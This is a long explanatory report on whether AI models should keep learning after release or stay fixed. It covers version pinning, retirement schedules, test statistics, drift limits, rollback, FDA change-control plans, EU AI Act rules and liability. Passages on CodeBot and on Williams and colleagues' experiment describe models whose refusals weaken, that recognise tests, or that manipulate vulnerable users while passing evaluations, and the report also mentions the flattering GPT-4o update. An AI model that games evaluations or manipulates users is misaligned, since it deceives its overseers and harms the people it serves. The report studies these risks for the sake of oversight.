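**Facts** should usually start as notes, because they change and a note can include a source and a date. Biderman concedes that constantly changing facts are hard to put into weights. A fact that is stable and true for everyone, such as the replacement of `load_table`, can also go into the shared model's next release. If the function changes again, a new note can override the weights until the following release.

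Most **preferences** can also be stored as notes. "British dates" or "no footnotes" takes only a few words, and the user can change it at any time. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' test, notes worked about as well as training. Adapters make more sense for preferences that people can recognize but not describe, like a newspaper's house style, if there are enough examples to learn from.

**Skills** are the best reason to change weights. A note can remind a model to check for blank rows, but a page of advice won't make it good at auditing accounts, any more than it would a person. If the skill belongs to one company, it can be stored in an adapter that only that company uses and can remove. If the skill is useful to everyone, it should be trained into the shared model with replay, and the model's old skills should be tested before release.

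**Safety limits** need to be stored in more than one place. A model has to recognize dangerous requests in wording that nobody anticipated, which requires training the shared weights. But those weights can drift, an adapter can weaken their effect, and a search can miss a stored note. The most important limits should therefore also be in ordinary software that users' feedback can't change. If an assistant must never send money without approval, the payment system should block unapproved transfers, whatever the model has learned.

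## What a fixed model makes predictable

A model's safety training can fade as it learns from its users, which is one reason to keep its weights fixed. People who prefer fixed models tend to claim that these models are easier to evaluate, behave more consistently for users, and are safer. The first claim has the best evidence and the third has the least.

### The argument from stable evaluation

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the case with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. A government institute tests CodeBot and reports on its abilities and risks before the developer releases the model. If the weights stay the same, the report applies to the model people are using until the next version comes out, but if CodeBot keeps learning from people's reactions, it covers only the first in a long series of models.

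If the model stays fixed, the developer's documentation also stays accurate, and an engineer who receives a bug report can reproduce the fault. If CodeBot causes harm, investigators can look for the cause in its original training without sorting through months of later learning. Scientists can repeat one another's experiments.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare this with ordinary software. A public report of a security flaw lists the affected versions, so anyone can check whether they are running one of them. They call a claim about an AI system "bound" if people can later use the system's name to identify the exact configuration the claim was about. An unbound safety finding may be true, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the model they are using.

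One way to handle updates is to test the model again after each one. Cursor has shown that a company can run automated tests on a shared model every few hours. But the Oxford essay's example of a serious test, a team of experts probing a model for help with biological weapons, would be hard to repeat that often. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that thorough testing after each step isn't feasible when a system adapts frequently and separately for each user.

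The Oxford essay also warns that a model tested continuously might learn to pass the tests. This looks easier to solve, because testers can switch off learning during tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend.

### Three ways a test result could expire

The Oxford essay describes three scenarios for what could go wrong in the months after CodeBot passes its tests. Some have more experimental support than others.

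**CodeBot's capabilities could drift.** It could get better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises a similar worry about a model gradually picking up dangerous knowledge in a pharmaceutical company or university lab. The experimental support is indirect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that adding computer code to a model's pretraining data improved its reasoning in ordinary language, so training can improve skills it wasn't aimed at. But that was pretraining at enormous scale, and the gains Cursor reported from live training were only 2 or 3% on its main measures. Nobody appears to have shown a deployed model acquiring a dangerous skill from its users.

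**CodeBot's refusals could weaken.** When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it may learn to give in whenever someone pushes back. This scenario has the best support, since even fine-tuning on harmless data made Llama 2 refuse less, and the raw labels from WildChat were biased against refusals. But neither result comes from tracking a deployed model over time.

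**It could learn to recognise tests.** Testers' questions are often formal and systematic, so CodeBot might become more cautious when questions look like that. The closest evidence is Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned to encourage harmful habits only in the few users who rewarded it, yet passed the standard tests. It had learned to recognise vulnerable users rather than testers, but its test results were still misleading. Freezing the weights wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a model can learn to recognise tests before its release.

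### How the same weights give different answers

A fixed model can still give different answers to the same question. The model assigns a score *z* to each token it could write next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random:

*p*(token) = e^(*z*/*T*) / sum of e^(*z*/*T*) over all tokens

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose `read_table` scores 2, `load_table` scores 1 and nothing else is plausible. At a temperature of 1, the model writes `read_table` 73% of the time and `load_table` 27% of the time, so a programmer who asked twice would get different functions 39% of the time. At 0.5, `load_table` falls to 12%.

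Customers could once reduce this variation by lowering the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed the setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, and that its recent models already rejected any value except the default. Google marked the setting for removal in July.

Some variation comes from the hardware. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain that the results for one request depend slightly on which chips the provider uses and which other requests the chip is processing at the same time. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the probabilities for the first token of its reply kept fluctuating.

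The provider can also change the software around the model. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, standing instructions that come before every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites three bugs that affected the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025.

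Memory and long conversations change behaviour too. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it doesn't adapt within or between conversations. By that definition, a chatbot that remembers its users isn't frozen, even if its weights never change. They also note that models can become less accurate and their refusals can weaken as a conversation gets longer. A user of a fixed model can therefore experience a version of the Oxford essay's second scenario in a single afternoon.

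New tools can make a fixed model more capable. Goemans (2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains", a category that includes better software around the model, more computing time for each answer, and access to restricted assets such as biological data. A test of the model alone would miss all of these.

Finally, the questions people ask and the right answers to them can change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which people start sending different inputs, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. Our programmer ran into concept drift when the library's maintainers removed `load_table`, which made the model's usual answer wrong. Studies of models that predict patients' outcomes have found that drift can seriously reduce accuracy if nobody recalibrates the models.

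Fixing the weights removes only one of these sources of variation, although that one may be the hardest to inspect. A developer can log the prompt, notes and tools behind a bad answer and compare them with last week's, but can't read weights this way.

### Whether a dated version stays the same

Version pinning means using one dated version of a model, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, even after newer ones appear. A customer who uses a general name instead, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, gets whichever version the provider currently assigns to it.

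In the best-known study of changing behaviour, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. This measure is strict, because correct code fails if the model adds a sentence of explanation in the wrong place. *Test Before You Deploy* also says the drop happened without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different. The study is therefore evidence that customers need pinning, but it provides little evidence of whether pinning works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

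The same review describes a 2026 experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

At least one paper has reported that a dated version changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to evaluate other AI agents. The study's measure of how strongly the evaluator influenced the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked their procedure and concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is possible, but a fault in the testing software might also produce exactly zero in all eight runs.

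Chauvin and colleagues collected more systematic evidence. They asked 189 services from ten providers for a single token every hour for more than four months, and looked for sudden shifts in the token's probabilities. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. The true number could be higher because they set a demanding threshold for counting a change. They also couldn't tell a change to the weights from a change to the software or hardware.

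Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models and none affected the 19 services run by OpenAI itself, which included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A downloaded copy of an open model doesn't change, but companies that run these models for customers can compress them or alter the software that runs them. One such company, Nebius, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

Ristea and Mavroudis found less reassuring results for OpenAI, which attaches a label to its answers to help customers notice changes to the system. In 69,600 observations of six models over two months, no model's label was stable enough to identify a single configuration, even for dated versions. The two findings are compatible, because a change of server software could alter the label without noticeably affecting the answers.

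Pinning to the original developer's dated version probably keeps the model's behaviour roughly constant. But only people who run the model themselves can be sure they are testing the same system as last time, since others have to trust the provider.

### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinned versions also expire. The table shows the main providers' policies, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules and Google's release notes.

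| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | They fail | GPT-5, from August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, after 14 months |
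| Google (Gemini API) | No fixed minimum | Some fail, and others go to a newer model | Google began redirecting Gemini 3.7 Flash requests after eight weeks |

OpenAI doesn't always give the full six months. In October it gave three months' notice that its dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027. Customers' fine-tuned models shut down along with the models they are based on, and from 6 January OpenAI will no longer let customers start new fine-tuning jobs themselves. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 will be available until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release.

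Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of letting them fail, as they would in an ordinary shutdown. On 1 December, it announced automatic redirection for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released seven weeks earlier, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. On Google's separate cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically fail, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

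Redirection keeps a customer's product running, but it defeats the purpose of pinning. When the library removed `load_table`, the program crashed and the programmer found out. If the library had quietly substituted a slightly different function, the program might have produced wrong totals for weeks.

These retirements affect scientists more than most customers. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of those mentions, the model had been retired by the time the paper was published or was due to be retired within two years of publication. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model versions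 tested became unavailable a month after the measurements.

But retirement isn't the main reason experiments are hard to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 69 software-engineering papers that used OpenAI's models, found only five suitable for an attempt at reproduction, and partly reproduced two. Most of the obstacles were the same ones that affect other research in the field. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open models for work that others must be able to repeat, and archiving the weights with the paper.

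### The costs of standing still

A fixed model keeps its known errors, and its knowledge becomes outdated. In the Oxford essay, a CodeBot trained in January has no information about a library released in March, although a saved note could supply it.

When an update finally comes, it changes many things at once. OpenAI advises customers still using GPT-5 to move to GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes them through more than a year of changes in one step. The surrounding software may also need work. For example, Anthropic's newest interface returns an error if a program still sets the temperature parameter.

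Whether large, infrequent updates are worse than small, frequent ones depends on the customer. Suppose a company has 1,000 automated checks on its product, and a small monthly update would break five of them. If it updated once a year instead, it might have to repair about 60 at once. That would be disruptive, but the company could choose when to do it. With monthly updates it would have less to repair each time, but it would never be finished with testing. A hospital would probably prefer the yearly update, while a start-up that changes its own product every day might not notice the monthly repairs. There is little direct evidence on which arrangement disrupts users more overall.

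Many people value stability for its own sake. In November 2026, a customer on the OpenAI Developer Community forum asked the company to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter". The clearest example is the protests over GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite strong objections from some users, according to Gend's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*.

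The protests are weaker evidence for fixed weights. OpenAI had released several versions under the name GPT-4o, including the flattering one it withdrew in April 2025, so people wanted to keep a familiar character rather than one set of weights. A model that learned slowly might have preserved that character better than a sudden replacement did. People can also be attached to a model that is bad for them. One critic, Terre, saw the campaign as a symptom of GPT-4o's faults, since the model catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*.

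Fixed models are therefore more consistent in a limited sense. A business that pins a version can expect fairly steady behaviour for a year or so, then a sudden change. People who use a chatbot through its app usually can't pin a dated version, and they are also affected by changes to the chatbot's memory and instructions.

### Whether fixed models are safer

Fixing a model's weights prevents users' reactions from gradually making it worse without anyone noticing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model that learns on the job will tend to become more like whatever scores well there, much as people rewarded for billable hours become less honest about their time. How far the model drifts depends on how tightly its developer limits the updates.

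A fixed model doesn't become any safer after release, however. If the tests missed a fault, every user gets it until the developer releases a new version or works around it. Attackers also benefit from stability, because a trick that gets past the model's refusals today will probably work again tomorrow. And the model's abilities can still grow as people give it better tools.

The flattering version of GPT-4o was a fixed model in the sense that ordinary users weren't updating its weights directly, but it still did harm. OpenAI could undo the update within days because it had saved an earlier version. Developers can also save earlier versions of a model that keeps learning, so that they can undo a bad update to it too.

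Having a fixed model and a learning one do the same work for a year, and counting the harm each does, would settle which is safer, but nobody has done this. Until someone does, the claim that fixed models are safer depends mostly on how good the original tests were and how quickly the developer can respond to problems they missed. Pinning can slow that response, since a customer who stays on an old version doesn't get the repairs in the new one. OpenAI allows for this by reserving the right to retire a model with less notice than usual when safety requires it.

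## Testing, reversing and regulating models that keep changing

A developer can let a model learn from its users and still decide which of the resulting changes reach the public. Most of the methods come from ordinary software engineering. They catch common, obvious faults but often miss rare ones, and they have less time to work when a model changes every few hours. Regulators have a related problem, because most of their rules are designed for products that stay roughly the same after approval.

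### Checks before and during a release

Suppose our programmer's coding assistant learns from its users, and a training run has produced a new checkpoint. The developer starts with **regression tests**, which would catch `load_table` if it reappeared and might also check that the assistant still refuses to write malware. These tests can find a fault before any user encounters it, but they cover only faults that somebody thought of.

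The tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If the developer keeps rejecting checkpoints that fail the same 500 questions, it will gradually select checkpoints that happen to suit those questions. It therefore needs to hold some questions back and replace the others from time to time.

In a **limited rollout**, the developer gives the checkpoint to a small share of users before everyone else. If the assistant has a million users a day, a 1% rollout reaches 10,000 of them. A bug that affects 5% of users would then reach about 500 people on the first day instead of 50,000, and the developer could hardly miss it. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 would cause one case on average in the small group, with a 37% chance of causing none.

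In an **A/B test** of the old and new checkpoints, the developer should assign users to the groups at random, because people who volunteer for early updates may use the product differently from everyone else. Even a well-run A/B test detects changes only in what it measures, which is how the flattering GPT-4o update came to be released.

### How many users a test needs

A rough formula for the size of an A/B test is

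users per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference the developer wants to detect. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Jackson and colleagues reported a 2.28% relative rise in the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code. If the share was originally 50%, it rose to 51.14%, and detecting that difference takes about 31,000 users per group. A popular product can reach that number quickly.

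Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a serious harm doubles from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000, the test needs about 240,000 users per group to detect the change. With a million users a day, filling both groups takes about 11.5 hours, and a company on Cursor's five-hour cycle would have released two more checkpoints by then. It could pool results from several checkpoints, but then it wouldn't know which one introduced the harm. If only one in ten harmed users reported it, the test would need 2.4 million users per group.

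Tests without users have similar limits. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 independent tests. So a perfect score is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't show that the rate is much lower.

These risks add up across releases. If each release has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault in 100 releases is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours reaches 100 in 21 days, while one that releases four versions a year takes 25 years. This comparison is a little unfair to the faster company, since a quarterly release changes far more at once and probably has more than a 1% chance of a fault. But a risk that seems acceptable for one big launch may be far too high for an update made almost five times a day.

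False alarms add up too. If the developer checks 20 unrelated measures on each release, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of harmless releases will set off at least one alarm. That averages one false alarm per release, or nearly five a day on a five-hour cycle, and staff will soon ignore them. The developer can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it needs more users to detect the same real fault.

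### Limiting drift from a tested checkpoint

A model can get steadily worse even if every update passes its tests. Suppose tests that compare each checkpoint with the previous one can't detect a drop of less than one percentage point, and each update lowers accuracy by half a point. After ten updates, accuracy has fallen by five points. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the last version that outside experts examined.

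It can also limit how far the model moves away from that reference. A common measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

drift = sum over possible answers of π(answer) × ln [ π(answer) / π₀(answer) ],

where π is the probability under the updated model and π₀ is the probability under the reference. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. The developer can subtract a penalty for drift from the reward during training, or reject any checkpoint whose drift exceeds a limit.

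Unfortunately, this measures how big a change is and not whether it matters. Here are three invented changes:

| What changes | Reference | Updated model | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the user's preferred date format | 50% | 75% | 0.13 |
| Refuses a dangerous request | 99% | 90% | 0.14 |
| Writes `read_table` instead of `load_table` | 10% | 95% | 2.0 |

The second change makes harmful answers ten times as common but causes about as much drift as a better guess about dates. Correcting the outdated function causes about 14 times as much drift as either, so a drift limit tight enough to stop the refusals from weakening would also stop the model from learning much that is useful.

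Averaging makes the problem worse, because if only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the weaker refusals add almost nothing to the model's average drift. A sensible developer would set a loose limit on drift for ordinary requests and a much tighter one for a separate set of dangerous requests, and would call the experts back if a checkpoint exceeded the tighter limit.

### Logs and rollback

On a five-hour update cycle, users might interact with five different checkpoints in one day. If someone complains about an answer from last Tuesday, the developer needs an **update log** to find out which checkpoint produced it. A useful log records when each checkpoint went live, who received it, what data and reward were used to train it, and how it performed in tests. It should also record whether anyone approved the release and, if so, who.

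**Rollback** means restoring an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is most useful when the developer notices the problem quickly. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, a company that produces a checkpoint every five hours will have built about 14 more on top of the bad one, and rolling back will discard them all.

After rolling back a model, the developer has to fix the cause of the problem before restarting training, because the same reward applied to the same data will probably teach the model the same behavior again. Rollback also doesn't repair anything outside the weights. Faulty code may already be running in a customer's product, and the assistant may have saved notes that preserve a bad habit.

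It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as the refusal rate for dangerous requests falling below 98%. Otherwise the people deciding will have just launched an update that looks popular, and they will have a strong incentive to wait for more data.

### Change-control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already asks some manufacturers to make such decisions in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency generally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change usually has to apply again. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found that the most common type of application took a median of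 151 days in 2024. A five-hour cycle would produce about 725 checkpoints in that time.

A predetermined change-control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for particular changes before it makes them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it the following August as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

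1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change. It states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately.
2. The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks set in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it should also cover monitoring in real use and the criteria for a rollback.
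3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The last part offers some protection against gradual decline. In a January 2025 webinar, recorded in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said manufacturers should compare each modified version with the original device.

The table shows some of the FDA's hypothetical examples.

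| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict something new |
| Skin-lesion tool | Working with more smartphones, if their cameras are good enough | Adding thermal imaging, or letting patients use it themselves |
| Cancer-imaging system | Finding lesions faster without losing accuracy | Using a different dose of the imaging drug |

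In the last example, retraining made the system process images 20% faster. The manufacturer could release the update without asking again because the plan allowed greater speed and tests showed that the system was still as accurate.

A real update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed much the same pattern. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the targets set for the original, on test data from patients whose records were not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients. A similar check would expose the damage in our date-format example, where an update raised average accuracy but failed the minority completely.

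A plan can't change what a device is for, and the manufacturer generally needs approval to change the plan. If a planned update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't simply lower the mark. The FDA treats doing so as a departure from the plan, and a company that releases the update anyway risks an injunction or the seizure of its products. The guidance isn't binding and plans are optional, but a company that has an authorised plan must follow it.

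### Automatic updates under a plan

The FDA's rules don't ban devices that learn continuously. In its guidance, the agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, and recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency first. At the webinar, officials said the guidance also applies to generative AI, though it has no specific recommendations for it.

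*AEGIS*, a paper published in October 2026, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. Even changes within an approved plan go through controlled testing, so the plans mostly support occasional planned updates, which are much closer to a new release than to Composer's live training.

The approach would suit some changes to a coding assistant. A plan could allow the developer to replace retired functions such as `load_table` if the new code runs and the other test scores don't fall. A plan for training on all users' reactions would be much harder to write, because the FDA wants a small number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test, and "respond in ways that users prefer" could cover almost any change, including more flattery.

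### How many devices use a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

Almarie and colleagues found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. In both counts most devices had no plan, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If both were right, only 15 of the 626 devices from 2023 and 2025 would have had plans, which seems unlikely given that the FDA finalised its guidance at the end of 2024. The researchers may have used different definitions or lists of AI devices.

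One likely reason is the effort involved. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a plan takes a lot of work before the first sale, and that it wasn't clear in 2024 whether updates would come out sooner. A company that expects to make one major change in three years may prefer to apply again for that change. Dabek and colleagues consider low use a missed opportunity, but they can't tell from their figures whether devices with plans perform better.

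Outsiders also can't always see what a plan allows. Only 72% of the plans had public summaries covering all four things Dabek and colleagues looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for telling users. Problems after an update may be hard to see too. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

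### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act covers learning systems, because its Article 3 definition includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page). The strictest requirements apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who can get essential services. These requirements would not normally apply to a general coding assistant.

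Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But for systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the original assessment.

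This resembles an FDA plan, but with less outside scrutiny. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including employment and education, the provider does the assessment itself, so it can set the limits on its system's learning and then judge whether the system stayed within them.

The boundaries may also be vague. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a paper from September 2026, points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. A provider might promise that a hiring tool's error rate will stay below 5% for every group of applicants, or only that the tool will improve with use. A regulator ought to reject the second description because it would make the exemption almost unlimited, but the Act doesn't settle whether such a description is acceptable.

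Medical devices are also subject to a separate EU law. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the two sets of requirements apply to a device that keeps learning. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, published in November 2026, reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with static models. The reform would add change-control plans to the medical law, but these would cover only changes that a manufacturer can predict when applying.

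Article 15, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of **feedback loops**, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

Suppose two equally able groups apply for jobs in equal numbers, and a hiring tool gives 60 of 100 interviews to group A and 40 to group B. If half of the interviewees in each group do well, group A supplies 30 of the 50 successes. A tool trained to pick people who resemble past successes will then favour group A even more, although the success rates were identical. The provider could reduce the problem by training on success rates instead of the number of successes, and by filling a few interview places at random. Without the random places, the provider would never find out about good candidates the tool had rejected.

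Providers have more time to work this out because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

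The Omnibus also amended Article 43, although the September paper still describes the exemption for planned changes as part of the law. Providers will still have to monitor their systems after release. The Commission no longer has to issue a compulsory template for this monitoring, but it must publish guidance by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Nobody will know how strictly regulators will interpret the rules until they apply.

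### Oversight built around releases

Government oversight of the most capable general models also depends on having a release to examine. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A model updated every five hours would go through 144 checkpoints in 30 days.

If the developer held every checkpoint back for the full 30 days, its users would be reacting to a month-old model, and live training would lose the fresh data it depends on. If officials examined only one checkpoint, users would soon be using another. As a compromise, officials could examine one checkpoint thoroughly, agree with the developer on limits for later updates, and repeat the examination when the model exceeds them. This would be a change-control plan for a frontier model, and its effectiveness would depend on the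 quality of the tests for dangerous changes.

Under some laws, whether a model is regulated depends on how much computing power was used to train it. Wilf-Townsend gives the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples, and argues that computing power will become a less reliable guide if models gain abilities from their users. In an October 2026 column for Mint, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan argues similarly that small models could become far more capable than their size suggests while staying below every threshold. Live training has produced only modest gains so far, so these arguments support reviewing the thresholds regularly more than dropping them now.

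Another approach is to regulate the company's practices instead of each model. Wilf-Townsend thinks that continual learning could weaken this too, because important changes might happen after the developer has finished its work. That is a serious problem if customers train their own copies, but less so for a shared model like Composer, where the developer still trains and releases every checkpoint. A law could require such a company to test each update, keep logs and be able to roll back, whichever checkpoint was live.

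Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor personal copies continuously, possibly down to each user's model. But a model that has learned from someone's private messages may reveal a lot about that person, so inspecting it could be nearly as intrusive as reading the messages.

### Who is liable for what a model learns

Wilf-Townsend describes a case in which a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it to an agent. The model keeps learning as the agent uses it and ends up illegally discriminating against some of the agent's clients, though nobody intended this.

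The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably knows the least about how to detect or prevent it. The software company chose to adapt the model for a business in which discrimination is a well-known risk. The developer has the most expertise, but may have had no control over the model by then. Today the people who understand a model best often also control how it behaves, which makes them a natural target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend worries that learning after release could separate that expertise from control.

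Wilf-Townsend doesn't choose between the three. The case for holding users responsible is stronger when they deliberately train a model to break the law, but such users may be hard to catch or unable to pay for the harm.

Matthan would divide liability between developers and deployers, using an analogy with electricity. Early household wiring gave people shocks and started fires, but nobody held the power company responsible. The law eventually made households responsible for everything beyond the meter. Matthan would require developers to build safeguards that survive continued learning, and their liability would end once they had done so. Whoever deployed the model would be strictly liable for any harm, even if they had taken every precaution.

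This rule would give deployers, who choose what their models learn from, a strong reason to be careful. It would also help victims, who wouldn't have to prove that a deployer had been careless. Matthan wants the liability to be serious enough to discourage anyone from using these models casually.

But the rule's effect depends heavily on the condition about safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless examples has weakened models' refusals, and no known method reliably prevents this. A developer that is protected only when its safeguards last may therefore rarely be protected. Requiring only a reasonable effort would leave courts to decide what was reasonable, which would make the rule less simple than the analogy suggests.

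The analogy works fairly well for a company that downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers. It works badly for Composer, because Cursor chose the reward, ran the training and released new checkpoints as often as every five hours. Cursor could hardly claim that its responsibility ended once it had supplied the model.

Cost is another reason not to put all the liability on the deployer. Suppose a good test for discrimination costs $50,000 to develop and $100 to run on each customer's model. A software company with 1,000 customers could test all of their models for $150,000. If each customer developed its own test, together they would spend $50 million, and most wouldn't bother. The software company should bear some of the liability, so that it has a reason to run the tests. The agent would still be best placed to notice that clients from one neighbourhood kept getting worse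 quotes.

Whatever rule a court applied, it would want to know when the discrimination began. If everyone had kept their checkpoints, an expert could run the same insurance applications through the developer's original model, the version the software company sold and the agent's current copy, changing only details that suggest an applicant's race. If only the agent's copy treated the applicants differently, the model probably learned to discriminate after the sale. If the software company had overwritten the earlier versions, this comparison would be impossible, and a court could reasonably hold the missing records against the company that should have kept them.
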